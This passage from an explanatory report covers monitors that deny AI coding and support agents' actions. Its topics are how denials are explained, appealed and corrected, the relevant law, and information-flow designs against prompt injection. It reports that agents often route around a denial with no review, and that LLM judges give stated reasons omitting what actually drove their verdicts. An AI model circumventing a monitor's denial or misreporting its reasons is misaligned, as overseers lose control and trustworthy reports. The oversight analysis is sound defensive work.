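| 1. Reads a public help page | 0 | 20 points left, deny, stays out | 10 points left, deny, stays out |
| 2. Reads the customer's contact details | 4 | 16 left, deny, stays out | 6 left, allow, goes back |
| 3. Reads the customer's payment history | 6 | 10 left, deny, stays out | 4 left, allow, goes back |
| 4. Looks up an exchange rate | 0 | 10 left, deny, stays out | 10 left, deny, stays out |
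| 5. Reads a note about the customer's health | 10 | 0 left, allow, goes back | 10 left, deny, stays out |
| 6. Drafts the email | 0 | 10 left, deny, stays out | 20 left, deny, stays out |

Each pass takes six reruns, one for each event. Deleting the oldest events first leaves only event 5, the health note. Deleting the newest first leaves events 2 and 3, the contact details and the payment history. Either set is enough for a denial, but would not be if any event were removed from it. Trying every combination of events would certainly find both sets, but it takes 2⁶, or 64, runs. For a session of 200 events, one pass takes 200 reruns, while trying every combination would take about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

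An employee who is told about only one set of records may appeal without success. Suppose the operator attributes the denial to the health note, and the employee shows that the note belonged to a different customer and should not have counted. The other records still total 10 points, so the monitor denies the email again. Deleting any one event from this history would not change the verdict. The monitor would have allowed the email only if event 5 and at least one of events 2 and 3 had been absent.

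One pass is enough here because extra events can only add points. If some events, such as approvals, make the monitor more lenient, one pass may not be enough, because an event the reviewer put back may become unnecessary after later deletions. The reviewer then has to repeat the passes until one removes nothing, which takes up to 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 reruns for six events.

Deleting events from the history also can't explain a denial caused by something that didn't happen. For example, AWS's share-sale rule blocks a sale without a matching approval even if the history is empty, so the smallest set of events sufficient for the denial is empty. The explanation should instead name the missing approval, and the reviewer can test it by adding a matching approval to the history and rerunning the rule.

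If the monitor is a language model, each deletion needs several reruns because the verdict may vary between runs. At ten runs per deletion, the six-event history would need 60 runs. Deletion can also leave a transcript that makes little sense, such as one in which the agent edits a file it never opened. We may learn little about the real session from a verdict on such a transcript.

### How far back a fraud model's score reaches

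Another approach gives each event a share of the credit for the verdict, called its Shapley value. An event's share is how often it would change the verdict to "deny" if the six events were added to an empty history one at a time in random order. Only events 2, 3 and 5 carry points, and these three can come in six orders. Event 5 changes the verdict in four of the orders, and events 2 and 3 in one each, so event 5 gets 2/3 of the credit and events 2 and 3 get 1/6 each.

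Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted this method to models that read sequences. To "remove" an event, they replace its details with average values from the training data. They then fit a simple sum to the model's scores:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if event i is present and 0 if average values have replaced it. The weight wᵢ is the event's contribution, and w₀ is the score when every zᵢ is 0.

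They tested the method at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, on a model for detecting stolen bank accounts. The data contained about 20 million events, roughly 70% logins, 20% transactions and 10% changes to account settings. In sequences that the model flagged as fraud, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and earlier events contributed 59%.

Most of the influence of earlier events came from the four just before the latest one. Events further back contributed close to nothing on average, but in a significant number of sequences, events up to 20 steps back contributed a lot. When Bento and colleagues grouped the oldest events whose combined contribution was below 0.025, the median sequence shrank from about 139 events to 14, though the longest still had 1,130. These figures measure how far back events affected this model's score, which may differ from how much history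 a bank needs to detect the fraud.

In one case, the model gave a transaction a fraud score of 0.84, but the transaction itself contributed only 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and two other transactions followed that change, and this sequence is common in stolen accounts. An explanation that covered only the current transaction would have accounted for almost none of the score.

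The method also revealed a possible flaw in the model. The customer's age contributed a lot to the scores, and a later audit found that the model's false-alarm rate differed for older customers.

The attributions are hard to reproduce because long sequences have too many combinations to test, so the method samples them. Even after the shortening, the standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs was about as large as their average. An operator who reruns the explanation for an appeal might therefore get noticeably different numbers.

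TimeSHAP explains the final score of a sequence, whereas a monitor for agents gives a verdict at every action. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to explain each prediction in a sequence, using only the events up to that point. The extension was developed for intensive-care patients, but a monitor that scores each action could use the same approach.

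### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Two experiments tested whether explanations help professional fraud analysts make better decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three analysts reviewed 1,300 transactions that the fraud model was uncertain about. They were most accurate, though slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. They were less accurate when they also saw the model's score, and an explanation of the score restored only part of the lost accuracy.

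*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work, for example by letting them pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. The explanations listed the six details that affected the score most. The study found no evidence that these explanations helped.

Each experiment had only three analysts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The explanations also covered details of a transaction, such as its amount, rather than which past events mattered. Pointing the reviewer of a denied agent action to event 3 in a 200-step transcript might help more, if only because it saves searching, but these experiments did not test that.

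### What coding agents return after a denial

In Codex, the agent receives the reviewer's written reason for a denial. OpenAI says Codex keeps the review transcripts by default, so users can examine past decisions.

Claude Code usually returns less. According to Anthropic, the agent in most sessions in September 2026 received only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". According to the November version of Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the reason in most sessions names the matched rule in square brackets, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The user can find the reason in the transcript, a notification and a list of recent denials.

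A user can print the full wording of the rule and look up the denied command. But a label such as "[Data Exfiltration]" doesn't identify the earlier message or action that affected the decision, so the user can't tell whether the classifier treated the destination as untrusted or failed to account for a message that permitted the upload.

Both tools distinguish a denial from a failed check. If Claude Code's classifier gives no usable answer, the user sees a message that the classifier could not evaluate the action. If Codex's reviewer runs out of time, the agent receives a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Without these messages, people might search the session history for a reason that isn't there.

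Allowed actions often have no written rationale. At launch, auto mode's first stage let most of them through with a one-word answer, so the operator would have had no reasoning to examine if one turned out to be harmful.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A rationale can be sensible and still omit what changed the verdict. *RFEval* (2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful if the reasoning and the answer form a consistent argument and the reasoning influences the answer. The paper tests this influence by inserting reasoning that argues for something else and checking how the answer changes.

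*The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a simpler test. A language model compares two answers, each with an irrelevant label, such as "written by a human" or "written by a language model". The researchers swap the labels and measure how often the model's verdict changes and how often its written reason mentions the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on six models with 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

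| Judge | Label | Task | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

For GPT-4o, the date labels must have changed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, yet none of its written reasons mentioned a date. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen3-235B's reasons often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the labels had almost no overall effect on its choices. Someone who relied on those reasons would suspect a bias that the verdicts don't show.

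Most of these judges are old models, but newer ones also give incomplete reasons. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, and to explain their choice. Tafveez then changed one fact at a time and asked again.

In selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection, removing the inspection's cost changed the decision 91% to 100% of the time. Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% changed only 9% to 30% of decisions for three of the models, and 66% for Opus 4.8, yet the models often cited probability as a reason. How the prompt presented the evidence could strongly affect close decisions, but the explanations rarely mentioned it.

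Neither experiment used a monitor of agent actions, so the rates may not apply to one. But the experiments do show why an operator should treat a monitor's rationale as a hypothesis and test it. If the stated reason for a verdict is the health note, the operator can delete the note and rerun the monitor. The same test is worth running on events that the rationale omits, since the experiments found influences that the models did not mention.

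Rationales may be more faithful when a judge writes its notes before it scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries in three steps. Each judge first wrote notes on every summary, with quotations as evidence, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. Irrelevant labels affected the verdicts and explanations much less than under the ordinary method.

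A monitor could similarly list the relevant events, then decide using only the action and that list. The list would be sufficient for the verdict because the monitor would have used no other history. But the monitor could still choose the wrong events, and leaving out an important one could make it miss a harmful action.

An operator could also do without written reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small classifier that answered directly performed about as well as a much larger model that reasoned first. The paper suggests that the tests may have been too easy for reasoning to help, or that moderation may not need it. These models screened prompts and responses, and judging an agent's action may be harder. In auto mode, the reasoning stage removed most false denials, although it was also given a less cautious instruction.

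### When an explanation reveals too much

A full explanation can disclose the information the monitor is meant to protect. For example, telling an employee that the agent had read a note about the customer's health reveals that the note exists. A precise explanation can also reveal confidential rules and help someone with bad intentions find the limits of those rules.

The law sometimes forbids a full explanation. A US bank that reports a transaction to the authorities as suspicious is not allowed to tell the people involved about the report. If a bank's monitor blocked a payment because of such a report, the bank could not give the customer the complete reason, however good its records were.

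Withholding reasons can lead people to allow too much. Xu (2017) studied how system administrators dealt with denied access and found that many resorted to trial and error, often because the system gave too little information. Some granted more access than necessary. A user who sees only "Blocked by classifier" might likewise add an allow rule that is far too broad.

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) proposes a compromise called Know, in which a meta-policy controls how much of the access policy a denied user may learn. Know represents the access policy as a decision diagram, a graph that checks one condition at a time until it reaches "allow" or "deny". It uses weights to choose which permitted route to access it suggests to the user.

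Suppose a monitor allows an outside email if the session has read nothing confidential, if a supervisor has approved the email, or if the recipient is on a secret list of investigators. The meta-policy hides the list, which leaves two routes to suggest. If getting approval is easier than starting again in a clean session, the employee would read "Ask a supervisor to approve this email". The advice is true and useful, and it doesn't reveal the list.

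This kind of feedback provides recourse but doesn't help the employee contest the denial. For that, someone allowed to see the hidden conditions has to check them.

Withholding an explanation can also reveal a secret, as the database auditor's refusals did. If a monitor explained every denial except those involving a confidential investigation, people could infer from a missing explanation that there was an investigation. To prevent this, the operator would have to give the same limited answer in some ordinary cases.

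### Specific reasons in US credit law

US lenders have long had to explain why they deny credit, but they don't have to publish their scoring systems. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer's application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation doesn't apply to coding agents, but "Blocked by classifier" wouldn't meet its standard either.

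The official commentary on the regulation requires a lender to explain a score-based denial using only factors that the system actually scored, without leaving out any that was a principal reason. A plausible rationale that had little to do with the score would therefore not be good enough. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, which resembles TimeSHAP's comparison with average events.

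But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In some cases, European law also gives people the right to an explanation and a human review.

A similar notice for the email denied on points might list "health information" and "payment history" without the points for each. A rule engine could produce this notice directly from the decision record. If the monitor were a language model, the operator would first have to rerun it to find out which parts of the history affected the decision.

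## What can be appealed, and what must then be corrected?

Suppose the employee in the email example learns that the monitor denied the email because the agent had read record C-77. The employee knows that C-77 was marked confidential by mistake, since everything in it is also on the public help page. The email can be sent only if someone has the authority to overrule the monitor, and the monitor will deny the next email too unless someone also corrects the label that C-77 left on the session.

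### Who can object

The user whose agent the monitor stopped is usually the first to notice a wrongful denial. The organisation that runs the agent may object to both denials and approvals, because wrongful denials disrupt its work and wrongful approvals lose it money or trust. Both errors can also harm outsiders. A customer may get no answer about her limit because the monitor denied an email, or a stranger may receive another customer's confidential limit in an email that the monitor should have stopped.

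An outsider, such as a customer, has the least information. The user can often open the transcript, and the organisation holds the decision record, but the customer sees only the result. She may not know that an agent or a monitor was involved, and she may learn of a leak months later. To appeal, she needs a contact who can find the decision from details such as her name and a date.

Users and outsiders can also want opposite things. If the employee gets a denial reversed and the email does contain another customer's data, that customer had no say in the reversal. When a denial protects an outsider, the user probably shouldn't make the final decision.

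The organisation can still carry out a wrongly denied action, unless the delay has made it useless, but it can't take back an email that the monitor wrongly allowed. It can only warn the customer, ask the recipient to delete the message, perhaps pay compensation, and correct the rule or label before the same thing happens again.

### Retries by the agent

After a denial, an agent often finds another way to continue, as Codex did in more than half of the cases that Trębacz and colleagues report. This gets work done, but nobody has reviewed the original verdict. If the support agent removes the limit from its email and sends the rest, the monitor will allow it, but the customer still won't have her answer and C-77 will still have the wrong label.

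If the agent just repeats the request, the monitor gets no new evidence, and the history now contains one more denial. A person who appeals can add a fact the monitor lacked, such as the mistake about C-77, or grant permission that only a person can give.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that repeated denials eventually bring in the user. But if an agent gives up after one wrongful denial, the user isn't brought in and has to notice the denial and object.

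### Codex's override

In Codex, a user can ask for a second decision on a denied action. According to OpenAI, the user enters the command `/approve`, which lists up to 10 recent denials from the current conversation, and selects one. Codex then marks that action as approved by the user and sends it through Auto-review again.

The approval covers one retry of the exact action that was denied, in the same context. If Codex denied the upload of a log file to one address, the approval wouldn't cover a different file or address, and a second upload of the same file would need a new decision.

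The reviewer takes the user's approval into account, but it can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. A company can set part of this policy for its staff, and the company's version takes precedence over any that a user writes.

### Claude Code's list of denials

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a "Recently denied" list, where the user can mark it for retry. According to Anthropic, when the user closes the list, Claude Code tells the agent that it may try that call again. Anthropic elsewhere calls this a retry with manual approval. It doesn't say in either place whether the classifier checks the call a second time.

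If Claude Code denies an action because the classifier gave no usable answer, it doesn't add the denial to the list or show a notification. The user can still find the failed call in the conversation but needs another way to run it. These denials seem especially worth reviewing, because nothing has judged the action.

When auto mode pauses after repeated denials, it resumes if the user approves the waiting action. The user's decision on that action doesn't reopen the earlier denials.

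| | Codex override | Claude Code's denial list | Claude Code's manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The user selects a denial | The user selects a denial | 3 denials in a row or 20 in total |
| What it covers | One exact action, for one retry | One denied call | The action now waiting |
| Who decides | The reviewer, after the user approves | The user, possibly with another classifier check | The user |
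| Main evidence | The transcript, the request and the user's approval | The denied command and sometimes the name of the matched rule | The request shown in the prompt |
| Effect on the rules for later actions | None | None | None |

To change later verdicts in Claude Code, someone has to change what the classifier reads. Anthropic recommends adding an address to the list of trusted destinations if the agent will need it throughout a task, and adding an allow rule for a command that should always run without review. To allow a single action, the user can describe it in the next message and let the agent try again. For example, "Force-push this branch" is specific enough to lift an ordinary block on overwriting shared history.

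Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Anthropic calls these hard denials, and an organisation can add its own, which its developers can't remove. But a developer's personal allow rule can override an ordinary block that the organisation added, so an organisation that wants a firm limit has to use a hard denial.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats a successful appeal as a precedent. Claude Code users can report a false denial to Anthropic, and Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the signals that OpenAI monitors. Enough reports might lead to a better classifier or reviewer, but until then other users can get the same denial.

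*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for a prompt and impartial second review. Codex and Claude Code both do well on speed but less well on impartiality. Codex sends the case back to the same kind of reviewer with little new evidence. In Claude Code, the person who wanted the action to run decides whether to allow it, and users approve nearly every request. Neither tool gives outsiders a way to object.

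### A reversed denial that still counts

If a check ignores session history, the correction can end once the denied action has run, because later verdicts won't depend on the denial. A monitor that uses history may have updated its state after the denial, so the denial can keep affecting verdicts even after someone reverses it.

Suppose a monitor denies outside email after a confidential read, denies refunds above $500 and ends the session at the third denial. The session with C-77 has gone like this:

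| Event | Verdict | Label afterwards | Denials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Agent reads C-77, marked confidential | Allow | Exposed | 0 |
| 4. Agent emails the customer about the limit | Deny, because of the label | Exposed | 1 |
| 5. Agent requests a $900 refund | Deny, because it exceeds $500 | Exposed | 2 |

The employee appeals against the denied email. The company's data manager confirms that C-77 was never confidential, and the email goes out. The agent, which has read nothing else confidential, then tries to send a second outside email. Its fate depends on how much the company has corrected:

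| What the company corrects | State after the appeal | Verdict on the second email | Denials afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict | Exposed, 2 denials | Deny | 3, so the session ends |
| The verdict and the counter | Exposed, 1 denial | Deny | 2 |
| The label on C-77, then everything after it | Clean, 1 denial | Allow | 1 |

If the company corrects only the verdict, the session ends after three denials, although only the refund deserved one. Lowering the denial counter keeps the session open, but the monitor repeats the mistake that the employee has just successfully appealed. The company has to correct the wrong fact first, then correct what followed from it.

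Nobody should edit event 3 itself, because the log is append-only. The data manager instead adds a new entry: "Correction to event 3: C-77 was public." The software returns to the state before event 3, which was "clean" with no denials, and recomputes each later state with the correction applied:

s′ₙ = u(s′ₙ₋₁, e′ₙ)

Here u is the same updating rule as before, e′ₙ is the nth event with any corrections, and s′ₙ is the corrected state after it. Reading C-77 now leaves the label "clean". The monitor would have allowed the email, so the denial count stays at 0. The $900 refund still exceeds the limit, so the count rises to 1. The company then changes the live state from "exposed" with 2 denials to "clean" with 1 denial.

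The company should also keep the old state on record. Rerunning event 4 with the facts the monitor had at the time still gives "deny", which shows that the monitor applied its rule correctly and that the label was wrong.

Subtracting one from a counter can give the wrong number even when no label is involved. Suppose a limit applies to consecutive denials, and any allowed action resets the count to zero. The monitor denies three actions in a row, and a person later finds that it should have allowed the second. Subtracting one gives 2, but the correct count is 1, because allowing the second action would have reset the count before the monitor denied the third.

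### Counters and stored verdicts in the coding tools

OpenAI's documentation doesn't say whether a successful override removes the original denial from the count of the last 50 reviews. In Claude Code, a denial that the user has reversed apparently still counts towards the next pause, because Anthropic describes no way to lower the session's total before it reaches 20. This does little harm, because the pause only brings back manual approval. But a monitor that blocks the agent after three denials, as ACP does, could stop the work if it kept counting reversed denials.

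Claude Code also stores some verdicts on network connections. If the classifier denies a connection to an address, Claude Code reuses the denial for later connections to that address until the current turn ends. In an unattended run, the denial can last until the run ends. One wrong denial can therefore block many connections. A user can clear it by changing the permission mode or the rules, but this deletes all the stored verdicts, so the classifier has to check the other addresses again.

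### What recomputation can't settle

The wrongful denial may have changed what the agent did next. For example, it may have requested the $900 refund only because it couldn't send the email. If so, the session would have had no denials without the mistake, but the log can't show what the agent would have done. An operator could reset the counter to zero after every successful appeal, which is simple but also removes correct denials from the count.

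Summaries are harder to correct than counters. If compaction has produced the sentence "Outside email is forbidden in this session", reversing the verdict won't remove it. The operator has to write a new summary from the corrected log and check that the sentence is gone. A learned memory, such as the set of numbers in DreamGuard, has no sentences that the operator can delete, so the operator has to run the network again on the corrected events.

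The mistake may also have affected other sessions. If 40 sessions read C-77 and the monitor denied emails in 12 of them because of C-77's label, the employee's appeal shows that the denials in all 12 were wrong. The company can find the other 11 sessions if each decision record gives the source of the state. It should then recompute them without waiting for appeals, because those users may never complain.

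Sometimes the correction makes the monitor stricter. If a record was confidential but had no label, every session that read it should move from "clean" to "exposed". That prevents further leaks, but the company still has to deal with the emails already sent.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began to decide fraud cases automatically with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency also used MiDAS to review claims from the previous six years, so some of the affected claims dated from 2007. The system's errors show how much can be left to correct after an authority withdraws a wrong finding, although MiDAS did not monitor AI agents.

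Michigan acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state also confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings made by August 2015 were false. This rate, about 40%, is presumably lower because the 50,000 include findings that people had reviewed. The state was still reviewing cases at the time and expected to find more errors.

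Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions and automatically imposing large fines and penalties based on them. People accused of fraud said they had almost no way to fight the accusations.

The agency later announced $20.8 million in refunds, but a refund doesn't give people back the homes they have lost. In Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, Democrats in the state legislature said that some families had missed rent or car payments, lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

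In the summer of 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's arguments and found that the people who sued were entitled to monetary compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). That October, the state announced a $20 million settlement of claims that automated false accusations had led it to seize property without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). The Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases.

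*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that there were about 3,000 plaintiffs. The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. There were far fewer plaintiffs than false findings, partly because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken a person's money.

Individual appeals are a slow way to correct a fault that affects thousands of people, especially if many of them can't afford to appeal or don't know that others have the same problem. Once an authority knows that a rule or data source is faulty, it can search for every decision that relied on it. It then has to undo both the findings and the fines and debts that followed from them.

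### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European data protection law gives people more protection when no human makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

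In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what such a person can ask to know. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) explains that the customer wanted to understand the basis for the calculation and correct it if necessary. Dun & Bradstreet did not provide enough information.

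According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. An operator can find this out by rerunning the decision with the different data.

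An organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same approach could work for a monitor's confidential rules, because an independent reviewer could check them without publishing them.

Article 22 may change. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* describes a proposal that would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions. The proposal belongs to the same package as the AI Act amendments. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part in May 2026, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the two parts had "diverged sharply" by June.

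The GDPR's right to correct data may help more often with a false history, because Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data about them corrected even if no significant decision has followed. A false note that a customer is under investigation would qualify, but the wrong label on C-77 probably wouldn't if C-77 contains only general information from the help page.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

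Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

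Unlike Article 22, this right to an explanation can apply when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI. But it doesn't entitle anyone to a second decision, so someone who wants the decision reversed needs another law or procedure. The right will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it would probably cover a European counterpart of MiDAS. Its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so that entry would not cover a bank's fraud monitor.

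### Notice and reasons in the United Kingdom

The UK has made new rules for closing payment accounts, which apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Starling Insights' *ICYMI* (2026) traces them to a 2023 dispute in which the politician Nigel Farage accused the bank Coutts of closing his accounts over his political views.

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* apply to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. A bank or other payment provider must normally give at least 90 days' notice before ending such a contract. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also state how to complain to the provider and any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

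For older contracts, the general minimum notice stays at two months, and the new duty to give reasons doesn't apply. Larger businesses can agree to give up these protections, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). The Treasury expects longer notice and clearer reasons to make decisions easier to challenge.

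The exceptions matter most for automated monitoring. A provider doesn't have to send the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the threshold after firms objected that reasonable belief would be too hard to establish. A customer whose account closes because of a fraud alert may therefore get neither the 90 days nor the reasons, even if the alert is false and the customer needs to challenge it.

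### Which rights reach a blocked agent action?

Most blocked agent actions fall outside these rules on decisions and closures, because they don't decide anything important about a person. The examples below assume that the relevant country's law applies and that the AI Act's high-risk rules are in force:

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | UK account rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor stops a coding agent from uploading a file | No | No | No |
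| A monitor delays an email about an account limit | Probably not | No | No |
| An automated system refuses someone an essential public benefit | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No |
| A bank closes a customer's payment account | Possibly, if fully automated | Probably not | Yes, for newer contracts, unless an exception applies |

Whether Article 22 applies depends more on the effect on the person than on the kind of software. If a monitor permanently stops an agent from paying a benefit, that may amount to refusing the benefit. If it pauses the payment for ten minutes while a person checks it, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

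A record of denials can also matter later. Suppose an employer uses AI to evaluate employees and includes the number of times a monitor stopped each employee's agent. A single blocked upload has little effect, but the total could affect a promotion. Annex III includes systems that evaluate employees' performance. If the total includes reversed denials, the employee may have to appeal again, against a decision made by people who never saw the original session.

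## Which designs keep coverage while staying auditable?

The mistake about record C-77 was hard to correct because the monitor had stored its effects. A monitor that stores nothing avoids this problem, so an operator should first find out how much of an agent's work a monitor can check without history.

### Narrow permissions and separate agents

The company in the email example could give each session access to one customer's record and one outside address, the customer's own. The agent could then tell the customer her limit but couldn't send it to a stranger. The monitor would need only fixed permissions. This fails if somebody links the session to the wrong customer, and it doesn't suit work that involves many customers at once.

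A login rarely limits access to what a task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions in it are authorised. For example, a support agent's login might give access to every customer's record when the task concerns only one.

Rules that ignore history are also easier to check before anyone uses them. Amazon's policy language Cedar computes each verdict from the policies, the request and the facts supplied with it. It stores nothing between requests, so an auditor doesn't have to consider what happened earlier. A Cedar rule can still depend on history if other software supplies a fact such as "this session is exposed", but then the audit has to cover that software too.

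*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) describes two tools for such checks. Zelkova tests whether Amazon storage policies have the security properties their owners want, and Margrave shows what a change to a policy would alter. Both need a finished policy, and somebody has to repeat the check after each change. Gheorghiu's own method can prove that a property will survive later additions. For example, it can show that a conference chair won't be able to review their own paper, whoever gets the job. The proof assumes that people add rules but never remove them.

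Some tasks need a combination of permissions that no fixed list handles well. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find published research and compare it with a confidential design document. A request to a public website is harmless before the agent opens the document, but afterwards it could leak the contents. If the list allows the website, it permits the leak, and if it blocks the website, the agent can't find the research.

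### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches labels to pieces of data and passes them on to whatever the agent makes from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft design of this kind called FIDES. One type of label lists the people who may read something. If the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result:

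{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

The monitor allows a message only if every recipient is on the message's list of permitted readers. In the email example, anyone may read the help page, but only the support staff and the customer may read her record. An email based on the record could therefore go to the customer but not to a stranger, whereas the single label "exposed" would have blocked both emails.

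The other type of label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything an outsider could have written is untrusted, and so is anything derived from it. The monitor can refuse a payment if untrusted text might have influenced the agent's decision to make it. This protects against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in a web page or email redirect the agent.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can say for certain which parts of a long input affected an answer. The cautious approach is to give each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. The session then effectively has a single label again, though with more possible values.

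Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping some data away from the model that plans the work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one of them, CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, processes outside data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

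FIDES is more flexible. It stores a restricted result in a named variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The model can also open the variable, but then the variable's label applies to its later decisions. A support agent could leave the customer record unopened in a variable, quote the figure from the help page and send the email with a public label. This exact case is untested, because Costa and colleagues hid untrusted data in their experiments but not confidential data.

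The FIDES tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and are simple averages over the four workplaces. The attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| Design | Policy enforced | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | Yes | 42% | 0 |
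| FIDES | No | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 50% | 0 |

Enforcing the policy stopped every attack but also prevented much of the ordinary work. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is hard if the file's text must not influence a payment. Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with labels, and with the stronger model o1 it completed 16% more.

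Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair to labels. The unprotected agent gets credit for tasks that, in practice, a person would have to supervise. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without needing any human approval, using the model o3-mini:

| Design | Tasks finished without approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
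| A person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels decide which actions need approval | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

PRUDENTIA, the paper's own design, tells the agent about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. It also lets the user declare a piece of untrusted data safe. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one careless endorsement lets all ten through. The comparison assumes that people recognise and stop harmful actions when asked, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study denied only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

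### When labels spread too far

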